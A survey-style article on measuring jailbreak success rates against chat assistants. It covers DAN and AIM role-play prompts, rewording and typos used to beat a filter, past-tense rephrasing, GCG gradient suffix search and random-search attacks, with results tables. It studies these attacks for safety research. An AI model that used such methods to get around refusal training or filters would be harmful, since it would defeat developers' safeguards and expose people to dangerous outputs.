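# Jailbreak success rates of chat assistants in 2023 and 2024, under fixed and adaptive attacks

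## What a jailbreak success rate measures

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model, a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The company that develops it trains it further to converse, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making weapons or malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets an assistant to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers have measured how often jailbreaks work since soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In 2023 and 2024, prompts already circulating publicly worked less and less well on new releases of the main assistants, but attacks that searched for a new input against each model kept succeeding, often on nearly every request in the test.

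Chat assistants learn to refuse late in their training. The text from which a model first learns contains plenty of dangerous material, and after that stage the model will often continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then asks people which of two answers is better, trains a second model to predict their choices, and adjusts the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. When the raters prefer a refusal, the assistant becomes more likely to refuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for jailbreaks, lists several related methods, including adversarial training, which puts attacks into the training data. Refusal is therefore a tendency learned from examples, and a jailbreak is an input on which that tendency fails.

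Most of the studies from these two years concern four companies' models.

| Developer | Released in 2023 | Released in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (March), new versions of both (June), GPT-4 Turbo (November) | GPT-4o (May, with new versions in August and November) |
| Anthropic | Claude 1.3 (April), Claude 2 (July), Claude 2.1 (November) | Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June, with a new version in October) |
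| Meta | Llama 2 (July) | Llama 3 (April), Llama 3.1 (July) |
| Google | PaLM 2 (May), Gemini 1.0 (December) | Gemini 1.5 (February) |

A product name can cover several of these releases. OpenAI has pointed the label "gpt-4" at different versions over time, while "gpt-4-0613" always means the version of 13 June 2023. Readers therefore need a date for any success rate "on GPT-4" before they can compare it with another.

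### Successes divided by requests

The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of harmful requests in a test for which an attack obtains a compliant answer. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 attack methods on eight assistants, using 160 forbidden questions. One method, a role-play prompt called AIM that anyone could copy from a website, had an ASR of 0.62 on GPT-4, which corresponds to 99 compliant answers out of 160. The reported spread of ±0.04 is about six answers either way.

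*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as a search for any prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) is true, where G is the harmful goal and LLM(P) is the assistant's reply. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that the judge should compare the reply with the original request, not the disguised prompt, because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Almost every term in the formula depends on a decision by the experimenter.

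A jailbreak success rate depends partly on which requests are tested. Chu and colleagues used ten questions for each of 16 kinds of prohibited content, compiled from five providers' usage policies. With no attack at all, the eight assistants answered an average of 6% of the questions on hate and harassment and 94% of those on AI usage disclosure, so a different mix of questions would have changed the rate for every method. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant has no obvious reason to refuse many of the questions, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that one of the ten questions on political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly permitted. Mazeika and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by filtering their 510 test behaviours to remove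 anything that many people might want for benign reasons.

A jailbreak's effect is the difference between its success rate and the baseline rate, which is the share of requests the assistant answers when a user asks plainly. On the 160 questions, the AIM role-play prompt scored 0.62 on GPT-4 against a baseline of 0.38, so it added 24 percentage points. On Llama 3 it scored 0.00 against a baseline of 0.39, so it made the assistant refuse questions it would otherwise have answered.

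*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into its main measure, the "resilience gap", which is the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share to the same requests under attack. Across eight open-weight systems (whose parameters anyone can download), unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. Three of the larger systems had negative gaps, meaning that they replied safely more often under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained a system to recognise the look of a jailbreak and reject it whatever it contains, but they also allow for evaluator errors and for systems that failed to understand the transformed prompt.

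A judge then decides whether each reply counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model with written instructions. Judges make mistakes, and the rate also depends on the standard they apply. Mazeika and colleagues count a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the resulting code would not run, because they want to measure willingness separately from skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, requires guidance specific enough to act on. A vague, half-wrong outline of malware could pass the first test and fail the second. Mazeika and colleagues also found that, under the phrase-matching judges of earlier work, changing the number of tokens a model may generate could shift the rate by up to 30%.

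The query budget, the number of tries an attacker gets on each request, can affect the success rate more than all of this. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1% and K is 392, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The higher score was based on the best of 392 replies to each request, chosen by a scoring model, while the lower score was based on one reply per request.

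They then asked Llama 2 7B each of Chu and colleagues' plain questions 50 times, with no attack but with the model's sampling made more random, and got at least one compliant reply to 83% of them. Chu and colleagues' own baseline for that model, from one reply per question, was 31%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the judges are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A method that reports its best result out of 50 tries therefore has to beat 83% here, not 31%, to show that it works better than repeating the plain question.

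Query budgets vary widely in published work. On Chao and colleagues' leaderboard, entries against one version of Llama 2, protected by a filter for odd-looking text, range from an average of 25 queries to 12.8 million. The 25-query entry started from strings its creators had already found by searching on the same model, so a query count can also depend on when counting starts.

Access is what the attacker can see and touch. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

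- White-box access means the model's weights and internal states, and with them its gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the output.
- Black-box access with scores means that the attacker can send inputs and read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.
- Black-box access to text alone is the position of an ordinary user.

Papers agree more on the levels of attacker access than on what to call them. An attack known as LAA makes random changes to a string at the end of the prompt and keeps those that raise the probability of a compliant reply. Chu and colleagues classify it as black-box, while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls it "gray-box" because it needs the token probabilities.

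A jailbreak success rate may describe a model alone or a whole product. Mazeika and colleagues separate model-level defences, such as refusal training, from system-level defences, such as a safeguard classifier that screens inputs and outputs. Attacking a downloaded copy of Llama 2 tests only the model's training, while attacking a hosted assistant also tests any filters the provider is running at the time. The attacker usually cannot tell whether the training or a filter produced a refusal.

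### Static, transfer and adaptive attacks

In a static attack, the attacker chooses the text before querying the target and does not change it in response to the replies. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the input in response to the target's replies, output probabilities or internals. An attack redesigned for a particular target or defence is also adaptive. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds an input by searching on one model and uses it unchanged on another, so the attack is static for the second model.

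Some attacks are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. An attacker might have a language model reword a public prompt once, without ever showing that model the target's reply. Nothing about the target has influenced the new prompt, and Timm and colleagues classify the attack as static. They define a "dynamic" (adaptive) method by "an iterative search against the target", whether or not a model does the writing. If the rewording model reads the refusal and tries again, the attack becomes dynamic.

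An attack that includes a scripted follow-up message is also treated as fixed. After the assistant answers, the attacker may send a second message asking it to elaborate or to argue against its own hesitation. The full conversation differs from model to model because it includes the assistant's answer, but the attacker sends the same messages to every model.

A suffix that an attacker optimises on one model and replays on another is harder to classify as static or adaptive. The best-known method of this kind, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes refusal unlikely when it follows the request. Timm and colleagues give GCG as an example of a dynamic method, but they mean a search that runs against the live target. By that criterion, the same string is adaptive on the model it was optimised on and static on every other. Outsiders have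 no gradients for GPT-4 or Claude, so a GCG result on either is normally a transfer result. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly assumes an attacker without access to the target's internals but allows prompts produced using gradients from a surrogate model.

Chu and colleagues ran LAA directly against each assistant. They then took the prompts it had found against Vicuna, an open-weight model with few safeguards, and tried them on the other assistants. On Llama 2, the success rate fell from 0.88 under direct attack to 0.21 with the transferred prompts, below that model's baseline. On GPT-4, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A low transfer rate is therefore poor evidence that a model would withstand a search run directly against it. Chao and colleagues make a similar point about defences, noting that attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case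 success rate.

A static attack can also be new and unpublished. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched the exact wording of widely shared prompts, so they rewrote and combined the underlying tricks into 1,500 new variants. Such static variants were enough to break two of the four flagship models they tested in July 2026. They tried each variant on a few requests and re-tested only the ones that did well. Each variant is static by their rule because it didn't change in response to a reply. But an attacker who keeps the best of 1,500 variants is using the target's replies to choose, which makes selecting a prompt harder to distinguish from searching for one.

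Attacks that repeat a request can also be hard to classify as static or adaptive. Sending the identical request 50 times, as Chouldechova and colleagues did, is static with a large query budget. Best-of-N, a published attack, randomly alters the request before each try and stops at the first success. It uses the target's replies only to decide when to stop, not what to write next, yet Xu and colleagues classify it as a method that needs iterative feedback from the target. Either label is defensible. For interpreting the success rate of either method, the number of tries is more useful to know than the label.

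Other papers divide attacks differently, which changes what "adaptive" means. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) defines an adaptive attacker as one who reads the response and revises the next attempt, which is close to FAR.AI's usage. *SelfGrader* (2026) has a "model-specific" class between static and adaptive for prompts built for a particular model, and it includes GCG in that class. It reserves "adaptive" for methods such as TAP, in which an attacker model writes prompts, reads the target's replies and drops the unpromising lines of attack.

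Nasr and colleagues use the strictest definition, calling an attack adaptive only if the attacker has modified it to counter the specific defence's design and has ample computing power. An off-the-shelf run of GCG or TAP with little computing power does not qualify, however many times it queries the target. A developer could therefore run standard GCG against a new defence and correctly report, under FAR.AI's definition, that the defence survived an adaptive attack, although Nasr and colleagues would not count the attack as adaptive.

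## Publicly shared jailbreak prompts retested on later models

Within months of ChatGPT's release, users were sharing jailbreak prompts on Reddit and Discord. The best known, DAN (short for "do anything now"), tells the assistant to play a character who is free of the developer's rules. A shared prompt is a fixed attack, so researchers can test an old one on each new release of a model to see whether it still works.

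The first such comparisons date from 2023. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), older versions of DAN worked less often on ChatGPT than newer ones, and the newest worked in all 200 attempts. The paper attributes this to OpenAI starting to block the older patterns and users writing new versions in response. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), the AIM role-play prompt got direct answers from GPT-4 to 78% of a set of sensitive questions in March 2023 and to 31% in June. On GPT-3.5 the rate fell only from 100% to 96%. Chu and colleagues report a higher rate for AIM on GPT-4, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt became more effective again, because they asked different questions, many of which GPT-4 answered without a jailbreak. When they repeated their tests every two weeks, nearly every attack became less effective on GPT-3.5, while results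 on GPT-4 were steadier.

### A year of prompts from public forums

The largest collection is in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which gathered 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. It identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags. Most of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt.

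Many of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts were copies of one another with small changes. Shen and colleagues grouped them by similarity of wording into 131 families, of which 11 had nine or more members, and took five prompts from each of the 11, giving 55 for the main test. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, such as fraud, malware and unlicensed legal advice. They asked every question five times with every prompt, for a total of 107,250 samples per model.

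The 55 prompts had an average attack success rate of 0.685 on the March 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 0.410 and 0.442 without a jailbreak. These baselines are high because the models readily answered plain questions about political lobbying, law and finance. On illegal activity, where GPT-3.5 answered only 5% of plain questions, the prompts raised the rate to 52%. On political lobbying, they lowered it from 97% to 90%, partly because the role-play interfered with answering the question.

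Shen and colleagues also ran the same prompts on PaLM 2, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. The average gain in success rate was small on some of these models (from 0.528 to 0.555 on PaLM 2), but the best prompt had a success rate of at least 0.91 on every model. People had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT, so the same prompt could work on models from several developers.

Five prompts had success rates above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. The tests used fixed model releases from March 2023, so they do not show that this prompt kept working on ChatGPT throughout that time.

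### Three releases of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three dated releases of GPT-3.5 to see whether OpenAI's updates changed the results. They added 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller families.

| GPT-3.5 release, 2023 | Plain questions | 55 widely shared prompts, average | Best of the 55 | 129 other prompts, average | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
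| 13 June | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

Success rates barely changed between the March and June releases. On the November release, the rates for 39 of the 55 prompts (about 71%) fell below 0.1, including those that had worked best before. Three of the 129 less common prompts still had success rates above 0.8.

ChatGLM, an open-weight model, judged the replies and agreed with human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400. An error rate of about 10% could hide or create a difference as small as the one between March and June, but it could hardly explain a fall from 0.671 to 0.103.

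The size of the decline depends on the prompts and questions. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested the same three releases. The success rate of handwritten jailbreaks fell from 77.2% on the March release to 66.1% on the June release and 51.3% on the November release, which had stopped most of Shen and colleagues' prompts. A method that used the target model to help write new prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three.

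### Had the model improved, or had OpenAI blocked known text?

When Shen and colleagues asked the questions without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of them on all three releases, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. On the November release, adding a jailbreak prompt cut the rate from 42% to 10%. The jailbreak text was triggering the refusals, because the model also refused harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, when Shen and colleagues attached the failed prompts to them. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard against jailbreak prompts without announcing it.

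They next tried to get past this safeguard by rewording the prompts. They translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase them under two instructions, or put random typos into 1%, 5% or 10% of the words.

| Change to the prompts | Average ASR, November release | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.477 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.344 | 0.600 |
| Paraphrase, first instruction | 0.376 | 0.687 |
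| Paraphrase, second instruction | 0.359 | 0.714 |
| Errors in 1% of words | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| Errors in 5% of words | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| Errors in 10% of words | 0.279 | 0.857 |

Misspelling a few words raised the best prompt's success rate from 0.477 to 0.857. The misspellings don't change the meaning of a role-play prompt, so a model that had learned to recognise the role-play should refuse both versions. The rise is good evidence that much of the November improvement depended on exact wording.

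Average success rates stayed below 0.416, the rate for plain questions, under every kind of rewording, so a typical reworded jailbreak still succeeded less often than the plain question. The safeguard must have recognised more than exact copies. It also stopped most of the 129 less common prompts, which a short list of famous texts would have missed. The reworded scores may also somewhat overstate an attacker's success, because an attacker would have to try several versions and keep one that worked. Beating a prompt's original score took seven to ten rewordings on average, and 1.6 to 3.3 for the best prompt.

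OpenAI may have put a separate classifier, trained on examples of jailbreaks, in front of the model, or it may have trained the model itself to refuse text that looks like them. Either could explain these results, since both could catch near copies and miss more distant ones, and the replies alone do not show which method OpenAI used. The ready-made filters that Shen and colleagues tested would not have been enough. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a public tool for flagging text that violates its usage policy, lowered the March release's average ASR by only 0.091. Two filters from other developers lowered it by 0.030 and 0.019.

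### Harmful requests in the past tense

Retesting old prompts cannot show how a newer model handles a fixed attack that its developer has not seen. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested such an attack, which is static by FAR.AI's rule. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as a question about how people had done the same thing in the past. They produced up to 20 versions of each request and counted a success if any of them drew an unsafe reply.

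| Target | Plain request, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% |

The number of tries explains only part of this, since a single past-tense version succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was half as high under the stricter judge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion warn that many replies from o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, were too general to help an attacker much. The method worked best on requests for generic knowledge and less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where they suspect that certain words made the requests easier to recognize as harmful.

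Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared their past-tense questions with an older attack, GCG, by sending GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o suffixes that GCG had found on Vicuna. As judged by Llama 3, the suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same rate as the past-tense questions. On GPT-4o, the suffixes' success rate fell to 1%, while that of the past-tense questions rose to 65%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took this as a sign that developers patch known attacks but their models remain vulnerable to new ones. That is plausible, but suffixes are also more closely tied to particular models than ordinary sentences are. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may have helped its suffixes work on GPT-3.5, and some of that advantage could have disappeared with GPT-4o even if OpenAI had patched nothing.

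A developer who knows about the past-tense attack can easily train a model against it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the 100 requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. They then tested the model on the other 50.

| Share of refusal examples in the training mix | Past-tense ASR, up to 20 tries | Wrongly refused harmless requests |
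|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The harmless requests were borderline and covered the same topics as the harmful ones. With a 5% share, the attack stopped working altogether, but the model also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. A developer can therefore block a known form of attack by training alone, even for requests that were not in the training data. This makes it harder to infer from the November 2023 results that OpenAI must have used a separate filter.

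Filters, like safety training, can miss harmful requests that are reworded in the past tense. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models, an input filter blocked 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense versions.

### How people rework a refused prompt

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, studied how ordinary users cope with a refusal, which random typing errors and automatic changes of tense do not show. They asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The half who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five out of ten or lower counted as novices in the study, and the rest as experts. Participants saw no example prompts and could try as often as they liked. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help with the writing.

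Most of the novices (39 of 46) began by asking directly for the story, and the model refused every time. Many then told it to ignore its restrictions, which also failed. Their next attempts were more varied than the experts'. Most experts imitated prompts they knew from the internet, down to character names such as DAN, while some novices presented the request as a way to protect people, a framing that Yu and colleagues had not found among 448 prompts collected online. Everyone who used this framing got at least one detailed answer.

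The experts did better overall, and some novices never succeeded. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. However, the task was fairly easy. In Yu and colleagues' separate tests of existing prompts, misinformation was among the easiest kinds of content to elicit, and GPT-3.5 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4. The result shows that people without special knowledge could get past a refusal in that setting, but it is weak evidence about more dangerous requests.

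Yu and colleagues also tested which parts of the AIM prompt mattered. Removing either the description of the character as amoral or the instruction never to refuse cut the success rate almost by half. Changing the characters' names had the least effect. This helps to explain why so many versions of DAN circulated with little changed except the name, because a new name could make the text look different to a filter without weakening the prompt.

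In the study's final step, a language model rewrote 766 prompts that had failed earlier, a second model scored the target's replies for harmfulness, and this repeated for up to 100 rounds. This adaptive attack succeeded with 729 of the 766 prompts. The other 37 were short, direct requests of one or two sentences.

### Old prompts on the models of 2026

Public prompts from 2023 have continued to become less effective. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, tested 11 jailbreak methods, including DAN prompts and the past-tense attack, on four Llama and eight GPT models. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within a single family. They prepared the attack prompts in advance, using Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini when a method needed a model. Most of the 12 models therefore received fixed text even from methods that normally adapt to their target, so the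 decline is weak evidence of how well those methods would work if an attacker ran them anew on each model.

A reply counted as a success only if it answered the original question completely. Some small models therefore looked safer than large ones because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak well enough to produce a useful answer. Since low success on an old or weak model can reflect a lack of skill, the decline on newer and more capable models is stronger evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

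In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. He applied six fixed templates, including a DAN-style role-play and several ways of encoding the text, to 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was one. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco does not report the DAN-style template separately, but even if it accounted for every success, its success rate would be about 1% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. On the same requests, the adaptive method TAP reached success rates of 8.52% on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5.

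Franco also tried persuasion prompts, a technique from early 2024. An attacker model rewrites each request once, for example as an appeal to authority, without seeing any reply. These prompts are also static, but the wording is new for every request. They succeeded on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.42% to Fable 5. On the later Fable 5.1 they succeeded on 7.63%, close to TAP's 8.75% on that model. A newer attacker model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, so better writing may explain some of the increase. Franco has not rerun the test on Fable 5 to measure how much.

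## Automated suffix search, by gradient and by random change

When a developer blocks a handwritten jailbreak, someone has to write another. Zou, Wang and colleagues automated that work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix to add to the request. Most of the suffixes look like nonsense because the search picks tokens only for their effect on the model.

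### How GCG uses gradients

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the reply likely to open with agreement, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. It targets this opening rather than a particular harmful answer because nearly all of the many possible answers can follow it, and a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The restatement keeps the reply on topic. Without it, a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, and the model would then agree to something harmless.

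In symbols, x is the whole input (the request and the suffix) and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the desired opening. GCG changes the suffix to minimise the loss

L(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)].

The loss is low when the model gives the agreeable opening a high probability.

Minimising the loss is hard because an attacker can only swap one token for another, not adjust it slightly like the brightness of a pixel. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single swaps at each step. One gradient computation gives a rough estimate of the effect of each swap. GCG uses these estimates to make a shortlist of replacements for each position, draws a few hundred swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each to find its exact loss, keeps the best, and repeats.

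The details of the search greatly affect the success rate. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also uses gradients but considers replacements at only one position per step. Given as many model runs as GCG, it found a suffix for Llama 2 7B that worked on 35% of new requests, while GCG's suffix worked on 84%.

To find one suffix that worked for many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the losses for 25 requests, including each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also summed losses across several open-weight models, hoping that a suffix that worked on all of them would also work on closed models, whose gradients outsiders cannot compute.

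### Results on open and closed models

Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that many later studies reused. They counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, it succeeded on 99% with Vicuna 7B and 56% with Llama 2 7B. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests did about as well on Vicuna (98% of 100 new requests) and much better on Llama 2 (84%). A suffix's effect evidently depends less on the request than one might expect.

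Zou and colleagues attacked the closed models with two suffixes found on Vicuna models and a third found on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open-weight family. They also joined the three into one suffix. The table gives success rates on 388 requests.

| Target | Plain request | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | All three joined | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
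| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for two models, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked, so it allows at least four tries. PaLM 2 had more, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Its 66% may therefore reflect up to 32 replies per request.

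A longer search did not always improve these transfer results. Transfer to closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models did not go back up. Zou and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting, with the suffix becoming too specialised to the models used to find it.

One of the researchers took the requests for which the suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each. Nearly all of them then succeeded.

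### Claude 2 and the 2.1% figure

Claude 2 complied with about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues noticed that newer models seemed more resistant, but they doubted that this showed a general improvement. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers transfer better from a copy to its original than between unrelated models. They proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether suffixes would then transfer better to those models. As a small step towards this, they optimised a suffix on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, and it transferred better than their other suffixes. But that result is an average over several closed models, so it is weak evidence about Claude 2 itself.

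Zou and colleagues also suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface, but not in its developer interface, was blocking some requests before the model saw them. The filter may not have affected the 2.1% result, because they set Claude's sampling temperature, which is normally a developer option and suggests they used the developer interface. They did get Claude 2 to answer a harmful request by manually combining a suffix with a short lead-in that disguised the key words.

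When a suffix fails in a transfer test like this, the test cannot show whether the model is robust or the suffix is poorly matched to it. Attacks that did not need gradients provided better evidence in 2024.

### Do suffixes transfer reliably?

Transfer varied widely even among open models. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded 70% of the time on Falcon, 12% on MPT and 4% on ChatGLM.

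The most direct challenge came from Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They optimised three suffixes on each of the three combinations of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, then tested them on 13 open models. They judged responses with a safety classifier, Llama Guard, and subtracted each model's baseline rate. On average, the suffixes added nothing on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling, but they worked to some extent on MPT and Guanaco. Among closed models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

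Suffixes optimised on the resistant models themselves did not transfer either. Those found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. Three suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that same model by an average of only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, before some had converged.

Meade and colleagues attributed much of the difference between models to training. The resistant models had been trained on comparisons between answers, using RLHF or a related method, while many of the vulnerable ones had only been trained to imitate good answers. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on replies from the chat version. The copy refused plain requests almost as reliably as the original, giving harmful replies to 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 0% for the original.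 Under GCG, however, it began giving harmful replies within the first few steps of the search. A model can therefore refuse plain requests very reliably and still have little resistance to an optimised suffix. Training on comparisons doesn't fully explain the difference, though, since OpenAI also used RLHF for GPT-3.5.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Zou and colleagues reported the best of several suffixes, or counted a success if any of them worked, whereas Meade and colleagues averaged over every suffix they found. Both sets of results would follow if a few suffixes transferred well and many did not. Meade and colleagues claim that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, and they say they do not rule out that such suffixes exist.

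The judges also differed. Meade and colleagues considered the phrase-matching judge in the earlier work unreliable. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG scored 93.3% on a very small Qwen model when the judge looked only at the opening of each reply, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the replies.

Later work supports the idea that suffixes differ greatly in quality. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that a GCG suffix acts mainly by influencing the last few formatting tokens before the reply begins. The suffixes that worked on the most requests had the most influence on these tokens. Weakening this influence at least halved the attack's success rate, with little loss in the model's usefulness.

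Transfer to closed models has remained modest in later tests. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), transferred suffixes succeeded on 15.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 17% to GPT-4, compared with 9% for GCG on Llama 2. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers the related problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Suffixes found on a small Qwen model worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and roughly a fifth to a third of the time on larger Qwen models.

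### Random search guided by output probabilities

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes a search that uses trial and error instead of gradients. The attack, which Chu and colleagues tested as LAA, changes a few neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps a change if the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with a word such as "Sure". It needs only the probability of one token, and OpenAI had made such probabilities available to developers in December 2023.

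Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack combines the search with two other components. One is a handwritten template, a block of text that surrounds the request with instructions for how the model should reply. They refined it by hand on GPT-3.5 Turbo and rewrote it for some other models. The other, which they call self-transfer, starts the search from a suffix that has already worked on an easier request to the same model. They adapted the attack to each model but not to each request.

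The experiments used 50 requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as the judge, scored the reply 10 out of 10. Each search could make up to 10,000 changes and restart up to ten times, though one run was usually enough. The Llama models also had standing instructions to answer safely, placed before the user's message in a system prompt.

| Target | Template alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
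|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, rewritten template | 72% | – | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B and 70B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

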